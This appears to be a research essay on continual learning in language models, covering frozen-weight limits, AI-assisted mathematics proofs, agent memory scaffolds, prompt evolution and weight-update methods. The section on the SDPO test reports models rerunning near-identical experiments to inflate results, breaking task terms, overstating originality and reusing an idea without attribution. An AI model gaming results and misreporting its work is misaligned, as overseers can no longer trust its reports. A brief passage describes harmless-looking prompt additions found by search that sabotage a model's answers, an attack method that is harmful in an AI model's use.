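Training a model on examples of learning might not teach it to keep learning after its weights are frozen. Byrnes gives the example of a deep Q-network, a game-playing program, that learns the Atari game *Breakout* from random weights over a million rounds. A developer trains a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict each next move the program makes as it learns, then freezes the transformer and lets it play by itself. The original program would keep improving if it trained for another ten million moves, but Byrnes thinks the transformer would not go on to discover strategies far better than any in its training data.

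An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible algorithm and identify the one the game-playing program was running, but a transformer can only learn functions that a forward pass can compute. Once its weights are frozen, it would have to use its activations to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights, each depending on the last. Byrnes holds that the only practical way to find out where a million steps of learning lead is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm and doesn't need to imitate it.

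Byrnes applies this to people as well. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate Joe's learning well enough to develop a field that nobody has invented yet. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to learn this way either.

One reader thought the transformer was more of a problem than imitation, since a network that carried a large internal state from step to step would not have the same limit on depth. Another pointed out that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a transformer doing eight hours of expert programming, which involves navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such work without learning anything new. He may be right, but this answer makes his view harder to refute, because he could attribute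 almost any success to what the model had already read.

### One step of learning per layer

Byrnes does accept that a frozen model can imitate a small amount of learning. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 how this could work. Suppose the context contains examples of inputs xᵢ with their answers yᵢ, and the task is to find a weight w so that w·x predicts the answer for a new x. Starting from w = 0, one step of ordinary training at learning rate η gives

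w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ,

so the prediction for the new input is

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

A simplified attention layer can calculate the right-hand side directly. It compares the new input with each earlier one (the xᵢ·x part), then adds up the stored answers in proportion to the match. For example, if the hidden rule is y = 2x, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and η = 0.2, then for x = 3 the layer calculates 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. The model behaves as if it had trained a weight, although its own weights stay the same.

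More layers allow more steps, so a network with about a hundred layers could imitate about a hundred steps of this kind in a single pass, while the deep Q-network needed millions. This supports the view that a frozen model learns quickly but shallowly, at least within one pass.

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of reinforcement-learning agents improving at small tasks, such as finding a hidden goal in a dark room. With its weights frozen, the transformer got better over repeated attempts at new tasks from the same family. Critics pointed out that the new tasks differed from the old ones in simple ways, such as the position of the goal. The transformer could have succeeded by searching for the goal and then returning to it, without learning a general method of learning.

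Byrnes suggests a better test, in which the experimenter stops recording the teacher well before it masters the task, then checks whether the student improves beyond the best performance in the recordings. He has looked for such a result in several papers and not found one. A reader offered a more recent system as a counterexample, but later agreed that they had misread the graph.

OmniRL, a system trained on a huge variety of randomly generated miniature worlds, is better evidence that a frozen model can learn. It learned standard tasks it had never seen, and its performance improved with experience as a real learning algorithm's does. It did not beat good conventional agents trained on each task, and it works only where there is a fixed list of possible situations and actions. A frozen network can therefore acquire a fairly general way of learning simple tasks, but these tasks are much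 simpler than learning linear algebra.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers have begun to train models on text from before a given date, which is one way to set up Byrnes's experiment. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913. Cayley published his theory of matrices in 1858, so this cutoff is about half a century too late to exclude linear algebra, but an experimenter could instead give the model a textbook on the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff early enough to exclude Cayley's work.

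An experimenter would first have to check that no text from after the cutoff had leaked into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* does this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, measuring how poorly each model predicts a short description of the event and its year. For the paper's model and similar ones, the error starts to rise shortly before or after the cutoff and stays higher. The check was less conclusive for *Lüshi-1840*. It predicted accounts of years after 1840 less accurately, but so did other models trained on old text, including some whose training text continued past 1840.

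Training text with a clean cutoff may still contain a concept similar to the missing one. Chinese mathematicians were solving simultaneous equations with arrays of numbers about two thousand years ago, so a classical Chinese corpus could contain something close to a matrix. Old text is also scarce compared with what a modern model is trained on. If a small model trained on old text failed to learn quantum mechanics from a textbook, it might have failed because it was weak, so the result would be little evidence about frozen weights.

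### What the new mathematics was made of

Byrnes supported his view by observing that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. That was before the autumn results, but even earlier in the year there were signs that models could build on a text they had just read.

The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes an experiment in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers gave the model a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student who had proved an exponential bound on the size of certain sets of numbers. The model first produced an improvement that Rajagopal considered routine. Gowers then asked for a much stronger result, and the model reduced the bound to a polynomial one, which grows far more slowly. It found the key idea in less than an hour. Rajagopal said the idea was "completely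 original" as far as he could tell, and that it used methods similar to his own. The model was therefore able to extend an argument that was new to it, but the argument was made of concepts it already had.

Mathematicians have built on some of the models' ideas. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Within a week, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). In September, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that companies which use open problems as benchmarks might close off lines of research without producing new techniques, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports. The reuse of the counterexample's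 technique is some evidence against that concern.

The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis looks more like recombination. The full Riemann hypothesis places the important zeros of a certain function on a single line, while the weaker version only keeps them away from the edges of a strip around it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human who had proved even this would have won a Fields Medal instantly (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*). But *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that the proof drew on earlier techniques of Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. A few weeks after the proof appeared, Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page (Superinteressante, *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*).

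### Inside the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

After Levent Alpöge announced the full proof, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that it was too early to know how much of it was deep theory-building and how much used existing techniques. Theory-building here means creating concepts that explain why a statement is true, as negative numbers explain the result of subtracting three from two.

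The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge, who traces the argument to Stepanov's proof of a related statement about function fields, systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov used the fact that a polynomial can't have more roots than its degree, even if a root repeated m times counts as m roots. He constructed a polynomial of degree d with a root repeated m times at every point he wanted to count, so there could be at most d/m points.

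Whole numbers have no obvious version of a repeated root, and the nearest thing is divisibility. For example, a nonzero number divisible by 2¹⁰ must have a size of at least 1,024. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the proof's basic argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the proof's central ideas as constructing objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. This looks like Stepanov's strategy applied in a new setting.

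Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem. In one of the dozens of surprising steps that followed, Claude proposed a long chain of theta lifts, with each lift imitating a further repetition of a root. For a sum over the numbers up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X. A theta lift is an operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Number theorists had long known about theta lifts, and about the elliptic curves that Rubinstein's account also mentions. The new part seems to be the connection between theta lifts and Stepanov's method.

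On November 25 Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, working with Claude, cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. On November 29 the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to two more families of zeta functions, taking three outside results as given. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page explanation of the proof's logic on December 2.

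On present evidence, the proof contains a powerful new connection between existing concepts, but perhaps no new concept on the scale of the matrix. That is still more than Byrnes's remark about conceptual frames would suggest. Terence Tao had expected a solution to need two things, one of which was a new connection between separate areas.

Alpöge used an internal version of Claude from October 6 to November 16, according to MeteoWeb. His timeline starts with an OpenAI result about Stepanov's method announced on October 6, so Claude probably built on some work that was newer than its training data. The original proof filled 175,187 files. At ten tokens a line, that would be about 174 million tokens, or nearly 90 times a context window of two million. If Anthropic did not change the weights during those six weeks, Claude must have built many of its later results on earlier ones that it could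 only read back as text. Byrnes had expected models to break down when the context contained a lot of interrelated material unlike anything in their training.

He could answer that Lean, the language of the proof, reduced how much the model had to understand. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a model can misuse a definition many times and keep the one attempt that passes. Byrnes had made a similar point about an earlier system, noting that people did mathematics for centuries without such a checker. Alpöge has admitted that the code "is full of garbage", the Hindustan Times reports, and Sernau's version has less than 0.5% as many lines, which suggests a great deal of trial and error. Even so, a frozen model with a reliable checker and a human guide can evidently extend a large structure it has made, provided that the basic concepts are in its weights.

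### An idea the models had not seen

Research on AI itself has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and improve on a strong existing method.

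Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the terms of the task, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved no measurable gain. Both models reran almost identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by chance, and their working notes show that they knew this. Their reports presented the methods as more original than they were.

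This fits the claim that models fall back on familiar concepts when they need a new one. But it is only one task, and both models are older than the ones that did the autumn's mathematics. Owen and Bye also found that models can fall short even when they have the idea. They tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of remembering it, but neither matched the original method. Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing SDPO, without saying where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several bad results.

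AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It points out that the benchmarks where agents have made progress cover only narrow tasks with easily checked results.

In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper. This was closer to Byrnes's thought experiment, but Fable 5 still fell short of the published result. The frozen model had failed to make full use of an idea in its context window, though the idea was a single technique built from concepts it knew well. Models trained on the paper also fell short, so Fable 5 may have fully understood the method but carried it out badly.

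## How far can notes, memory and a self-editing scaffold take an agent?

Much of what an agent needs to learn at work is easier than linear algebra or a new training method. The lesson about the local database uses only concepts the model already has, so a sentence of text can carry it from one session to the next. An agent with a frozen model improves through changes around the model, such as to its instructions, notes, tools or scaffold.

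*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes a learning agent by its weights θ and by a state s that the scaffold keeps between sessions. New experience e can change either. If the weights are frozen, learning reduces to

sₙ₊₁ = U(sₙ, eₙ),

where U is the procedure that turns experience into a new set of notes or tools. How much the agent learns depends on how good U is.

### One lesson, from a failed test to a rule

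The coding agent runs the payments tests, and they fail. The scaffold records the agent's commands, the error messages and the eventual fix. When the job ends, the scaffold calls the model again and asks it to reflect by comparing what it tried with what happened. The model writes a lesson: "When the payments tests fail with a connection error, start the local database." The scaffold files the lesson under a key, a short description of when it should be useful. On a later job, the scaffold compares the new task with its keys and copies the best-matching lessons into the context window. Afterwards the agent can rate, rewrite or delete the lesson.

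Suppose the tests for refunds and invoices later fail for the same reason. The agent could replace its three notes with one rule that any service storing transactions needs the local database before its tests will run. The rule would also cover a fourth such service that the agent has never worked on.

The note can fail in several ways. If it mentions only payments, it's too narrow to help with refunds. If it tells the agent to start the database before all tests, it's too broad and could spoil tests meant to run without one. The agent may never fetch a note filed under "payments tests" when it searches for "invoices, connection refused". If the team moves its tests to a hosted database, the note becomes outdated, and the agent will keep starting a local database that nothing uses.

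Reflection can also produce a false lesson. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. The coding agent gets such feedback from its tests, which pass once the database is running.

### Instruction files and skills

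The simplest store is a text file that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md files, which contain build commands and project conventions. Claude writes the other kind, called auto memory, from users' corrections and its own discoveries, and Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Anthropic advises people to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, which is the same learning loop except that a person does the reflecting.

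Every line of a CLAUDE.md file takes up space in the context window, and Claude follows long files less reliably, so Anthropic recommends keeping each one under 200 lines. A team can put narrower instructions in rules that load only when Claude works with matching files. For example, the database lesson could load only when Claude opens the payments code. Longer procedures go into skills, which load when a user invokes them or Claude judges them relevant.

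Nothing forces the model to follow this text, so a developer who needs to rule out an action has to block it with a separate program. If two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Claude Code has an audit command that looks for contradictions, references to missing files and instructions written for older models. It proposes edits and makes them only after the user agrees.

### When old lessons get in the way

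An agent with thousands of lessons needs to store them in a memory bank, from which the scaffold fetches only a few at a time. Adding a note doesn't overwrite earlier ones, so a memory bank might avoid catastrophic forgetting. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this idea in two simulated worlds.

Hu and colleagues tested a frozen model, Qwen-Plus, in two environments. In each, the model worked through 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, one kind easier and the other harder, adding to its memory as it went. They then measured its success on 100 new tasks. In ALFWorld, a household described in text, the easier task was to put an object somewhere and the harder one was to put a clean object somewhere. In BabyAI, a world of rooms on a grid, the easier task was to reach or pick up objects and open doors, and the harder one was to find a given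 object. They compared storing full records of past attempts with storing about three short lessons from each attempt.

| Harder task | Kind of memory | Success without memory | With memory of this task only | With memory of the easier task as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a clean object somewhere | Full records | 54% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Put a clean object somewhere | Short lessons | 54% | 65.5% | 72% |
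| Find an object | Full records | 49% | 53.5% | 46% |
| Find an object | Short lessons | 49% | 46% | 55% |

Full records worked better than short lessons as long as the agent stuck to one kind of task. When it also had full records from the easier task, its success fell in both ALFWorld and BabyAI, and in BabyAI it did worse than with no memory. Short lessons from the easier task helped in both. In ALFWorld, the extra records lowered success by 26 points on tasks the agent couldn't solve without memory, but did no harm on tasks it could already solve.

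In one of the failures, the agent had to put a clean bowl in the fridge, and the scaffold fetched the record of an earlier success with a bowl that hadn't needed washing. The agent reasoned that a bowl on a dining table was probably clean, put it straight in the fridge and failed. An agent without the old record washed the bowl first. The record was too narrow because it included every step of one success but not the conditions under which those steps were enough.

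Hu and colleagues also tried filing each short lesson separately, so that the scaffold could retrieve the most relevant ones. In BabyAI's search task, the agent wrote many nearly identical notes about scanning rooms and trying doors. The retrieval program, which matches words, ranked the same note first for 88% of the test tasks. The agent found the object 32% of the time, 17 percentage points less than with no memory.

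These notes also crowded out older ones. With separate notes, the agent had reached 75.5% on BabyAI's easier tasks, but this fell to 65.5% after it moved on to the search task. The old notes were still in the bank, but searches often returned the new ones instead. So an agent can forget even when its weights are frozen, because new lessons can displace old ones from the few places available in the context window.

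The study used one model and one retrieval method and ran each test twice, so differences of a few points could be chance. But *From Storage to Experience* also warns that unlimited memory growth harms agents, because errors spread through the store. *REM* (2026) reports that coding agents' stored experience rarely builds on itself in practice. It argues that a memory's value depends on the state of the agent receiving it, so finding the most similar past case isn't enough.

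### Learning from verdicts and corrections

Many deployed agents get some feedback on their work, such as a customer accepting a solution or a colleague correcting it. In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested whether a frozen model can learn from such feedback. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

The agent attempted 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of τ-bench, a standard test for agents. In each task, it talks to a customer played by another model, searches about 700 documents for the bank's rules, and has to leave the bank's database in the correct state. It tried every task once before repeating any, and tried each one four times in total.

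The comparison agent could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. A second agent was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed. The second and third agents wrote at least one lesson per attempt, usually in the form "when the customer does this, then do that". After a failure, the second agent knew only that it had failed, so it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead.

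| Model | No memory | Verdicts | Corrections | Reading the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

The percentages are averages over all four attempts. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on its first attempt and 23 on its fourth. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. It solved three of those 22 on the first attempt, before it could have stored a lesson about them, so part of this gain may be luck. After solving a task, the agent with corrections solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time.

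One could object that the agent was given the answer and then asked the same question. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation, and that the notes also helped a different model. This makes simple copying unlikely, but the experiment didn't test new kinds of task. The agents' first attempts at each task suggest that the lessons were narrow. By the later tasks in the first round, the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the learning agents did about as well as the agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule.

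The feedback was also perfectly reliable, unlike real feedback. Even so, the results are good evidence that a frozen model can get better at recurring work when someone tells it what it should have done.

### Rewriting the prompt

An agent can also learn by changing its prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every task. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that evolves prompts by trial and error. GEPA picks a prompt π from a pool and runs the agent on a small batch of practice tasks. It collects the scores, along with the agent's reasoning and any error messages. A language model reads all this and writes a revised prompt, π′. GEPA runs the same batch again and adds π′ to the pool only if

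average score with π′ > average score with π.

It then scores the new prompt on a larger set of tasks, which it uses to decide which prompts to develop further.

Always developing the prompt with the best average score can stop producing improvements, so GEPA picks from the prompts that score highest on at least one task. Suppose prompt A scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 on three tasks, B scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and C scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A leads on one task and B on two, so GEPA picks A a third of the time and B two thirds. C has a higher average than A, but GEPA never picks it because B beats it on every task, whereas A may contain a useful idea that B lacks. In one comparison on four benchmarks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always choosing the prompt with the best average.

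Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. It also improved the smaller Qwen3 8B more than reinforcement learning did, with far fewer practice runs. But as the agent-software company Letta points out, GEPA looks for the best prompt for one kind of task. To make it a continual learner, a company would have to keep running it on new work.

Repeated rewriting can also erase useful notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

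Their own method, ACE, never has the model rewrite the whole text. It keeps a list C of short entries, each with a count of how often it has helped or misled the agent. After a task, one call to the model extracts lessons from the attempt and another turns them into a small set of changes, Δ. An ordinary program then makes the update

Cₙ₊₁ = remove duplicates (Cₙ + Δₙ).

In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, ACE raised an agent's average score from 42.4% to 56.1% as it worked through the test. The agent was never shown the right answers, but it could see whether its code ran. Without such a signal, learning can make an agent worse. On a task labelling items in financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it had the correct answers to learn from, and lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't.

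Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise generalisations. This may still be compatible with the finding that short lessons transfer better, because detail seems to help with familiar work but mislead when the work changes. Their system, ACE, was tested on the same kind of work its notes came from, and full records also worked best in ALFWorld under those conditions.

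### Skills as programs, and scaffolds that edit themselves

Agents can store procedures as code as well as text. Voyager, an early example from 2023, built a library of working programs as it played *Minecraft*. Tablan and colleagues describe more recent systems, including Memento-Skills, which develops folders of executable skills; AutoSkill, which keeps successive versions of each skill; and Trace2Skill, which combines many past attempts into a single skill document. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups past attempts by their underlying workflow before extracting a skill, and reports less forgetting and better transfer.

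*Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) stores experience as code because collections of written notes become stale, repetitive or inconsistent, and are hard to check. For example, an agent can test a script that starts a database by running it. If the database moves, the script will probably fail with an error, but a written note would give no sign that it was wrong.

The scaffold is a program too, so an agent that can write code can rewrite it. SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025, raised its score this way from 17% to 53% on a sample of real software repairs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for a real agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each modified version on coding problems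 instead. It also keeps a varied collection of earlier versions to build on, much as GEPA keeps several prompts. Its score on software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. Similar features have since reached commercial products, such as Letta's Mods, introduced in June 2026, which let agents adapt the scaffold they run in.

Chen and colleagues note that changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely, while a revised answer is gone when the task ends. They also find that self-improvement works best where a reliable check exists, as in mathematics and code. In nearly all the work they survey, the system improves against a standard it can't change. A self-editing agent can therefore become much better at software repairs that come with tests, but it has no comparable guide for deciding which repairs are worth making.

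### The case for text, and its limits

Letta argues that learning in text has commercial advantages. People can read what an agent has learned, correct or delete a bad lesson, restore an earlier version of the file, and keep the notes when they switch to a new model. A company that instead trained models on its users' experience would have to maintain separate weights for each user or risk leaking private data between them.

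There is good evidence that one model's notes can help another. Mistral Large did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, and prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. However, Tablan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one model's notes made another perform worse than it did without notes, because they included habits that suited only the first model. Notes can also transfer between users with different work, though the benefit may be small. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), one user's stored procedures raised accuracy on another's tasks from 72% to 75%.

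You can't always tell what a note will do by reading it. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. One addition, which included trivia about honey and dolphins, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's responses ended with a placeholder instead of an answer.

Text also takes up space in a model's context window, and models reason less well as the window fills. Summaries save space, but Tablan and colleagues cite a study in which compressing an agent's memory lost 60% of the facts in it. Cost may be less of a problem, because a provider can reuse its calculations for text that hasn't changed. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, this reuse cut the cost of reading ACE's long notes by 83%.

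Writing good notes is the harder problem. Letta, which has good reason to be optimistic, said in June 2026 that models use context very well but don't reliably write notes that stay useful for future tasks. It calls the result "memory rot". It also expects agents to eventually transfer some of their notes into their weights, mainly for efficiency.

### Better notes or better concepts?

When the coding agent replaces three notes about the database with one rule that covers the old cases and a new one, it does something like concept refactoring. But the model already had the concepts of database, service and test, and the rule only combines them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would presumably group this with learning to sort objects by whether they are red and smaller than a microwave.

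Many merging methods are even more modest. When similar situations call for different actions, Spark's agents may merge the two rules into one that lists both actions, each with its own "if". This prevents a conflict, but it doesn't find a principle that explains both cases in the way that linear maps explained why some equations have no solution. ACE deliberately avoids compressing its notes. Nobody can test a rewritten paragraph of advice the way DreamCoder tests its programs, so the rewrite may lose something important without anyone noticing.

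Some systems are designed to generalise. Spark can derive new lessons from groups of related ones, and Hippocam, the system in *Use and Disuse* (2026), makes experience more abstract as it ages. A library of code skills could go furthest, because new skills can call old ones. If an agent found a routine that many of its skills shared and rewrote them to use it, it would be refactoring as DreamCoder does, but the model's own concepts wouldn't change. If Byrnes is right, a frozen model also couldn't absorb a truly unfamiliar idea from its notes, however well organised they were.

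Hu and colleagues did measure whether later learning improved performance on earlier tasks, which would be a sign of refactoring. In BabyAI, agents learned the search task and then moved on to easier tasks. Their success at searching fell by 4 points with full records but rose by about 3 with short lessons, as one would expect if the later lessons had improved the agent's general approach. But with 100 test tasks and two runs, a change of 3 points could easily be chance. The lessons were also practical tips, such as turning back from an empty room with no other doors, which the model could follow using concepts it already had.

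## How can experience be written into the weights?

Instead of giving an agent notes to reread, a developer can train its model on the agent's experience.

Suppose the coding agent is now adding features to the payments program. The team stores every amount as a whole number of cents to avoid rounding errors. On Monday the agent writes a refund function that stores $12.50 as 12.50, and a developer tells it to store 1250 instead. The agent makes the same mistake in the invoice code on Wednesday and in the discount code on Friday, and gets the same correction each time. A line in an instruction file might well fix this, but we can also use the three corrections to show how each kind of weight update works.

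### Three choices behind every update

Training the model on these corrections means deciding what to train on, what signal will mark an answer as good, and which weights may change.

The transcripts are the obvious training material, but each contains a wrong function as well as the correction. Ordinary training on text lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁),

where sₜ is the token at position t and p_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives it. When the text consists of example answers, this is supervised fine-tuning. It treats every token as correct, so training on the full transcripts would make the model more likely to write 12.50 as well as 1250. A developer could keep only the corrected code, or have a model rewrite the lesson in a more useful form. The signal could also come from a score, as in reinforcement learning, or from a copy of the model that has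 read the correction.

Training that can change every weight has the most freedom, but also puts the most old knowledge at risk. The usual alternative is an adapter. LoRA, the common kind, freezes each table of weights W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Here, 8 is the adapter's rank. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

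### Training data that the model writes itself

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the choice of training material. In its method, SEAL, the model writes this material itself, much as a student rewrites lecture notes before an exam.

SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads some new material C and writes a "self-edit" E, such as a list of facts that follow from C. The program then fine-tunes an adapter on E, which gives the updated weights

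θ′ = SFT(θ, E).

The outer loop uses reinforcement learning to teach the model which self-edits are worth writing. The program tests the updated model on questions about the material, without C in its context window. In the basic version, the reward is 1 if the model does better with weights θ′ than with weights θ, and 0 otherwise. The program then fine-tunes the model on the self-edits that earned a reward, so that it writes more like them. Zweiger and colleagues tried more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithms but found them unstable.

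For the payments agent, C would be the three corrections. A self-edit might include "The program stores a $12.50 refund as 1250" and "Divide by 100 only when displaying a price". The test could be a fourth task, such as calculating shipping fees, which the model fails if its code uses decimals. The inner loop would change the adapter, and the outer loop would make the model better at turning later corrections into training text.

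Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. They ran the outer loop for two rounds of 50 passages, sampled five self-edits for each passage and kept the best. For the final test, the model learned 200 new passages, either one at a time or all in a single training run, and had to answer 974 questions about them without seeing the text.

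| Training material | One passage at a time | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passages alone barely helped, although the model could understand them in context. Most of the improvement came from training on restatements of the content, and reinforcement learning made a small model's restatements as good as GPT-4.1's.

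In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights had to solve puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The self-edit was a choice of training settings, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. On eight new puzzles, 72.5% of SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The model solved none of them from context alone. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that were solvable with good settings, and the model solved all of them when people chose the settings. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but gives little evidence of its ability to solve ARC puzzles in general.

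SEAL takes a lot of compute because it has to train and test a model to find out whether a self-edit helped. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one round on the SQuAD passages needed 750 trials, or about six hours on two H100 GPUs. Testing also requires questions with known answers, though Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own while it still has the passage. When they applied self-edits one after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, so SEAL does not solve catastrophic forgetting.

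*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure for improving the system, including code that changes the scaffold. But its experiments, like SEAL's, only let the model choose training data and settings.

### The model as its own teacher

With Monday's correction in its context, the agent would probably write Wednesday's invoice code correctly. Self-distillation trains the model to give the same answers without the correction.

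Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version SDFT. Let x be a task, c a worked example and y an answer. The student is the model given only x, and the teacher is the same model given x and c. (The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.) The student writes an answer, and training lowers

L(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) log [ π_θ(y|x) / π(y|x, c) ],

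where π_θ(y|x) is the student's probability of giving answer y and π(y|x, c) is the teacher's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two agree. Suppose the student uses decimals with probability 0.8 and cents with probability 0.2, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95. The loss is

0.8 log(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.95) ≈ 1.9,

and training reduces it by moving the student towards cents. (Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results by swapping the two distributions in the formula, with the student still writing the answers.) In practice the comparison is made token by token, so the largest corrections fall on the few places where a decimal or a whole number is at stake.

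The student writes the answers itself, so it gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't provide this practice because it only shows a model what an expert did. The teacher, which is the same model given a worked example, also stays fairly close to how the model already behaves, and smaller departures tend to cause less forgetting. On a tool-use test, the worked example raised the model's success from 42% to 100%. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

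Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions, then use software tools, then reason about medical cases. With SDFT, the model kept each skill as it learned the next. With supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next. They also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach the model about natural disasters of 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. After SDFT, the model answered 89% of questions correctly in every detail, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after training on the articles themselves. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98%, 80% and 7% respectively.

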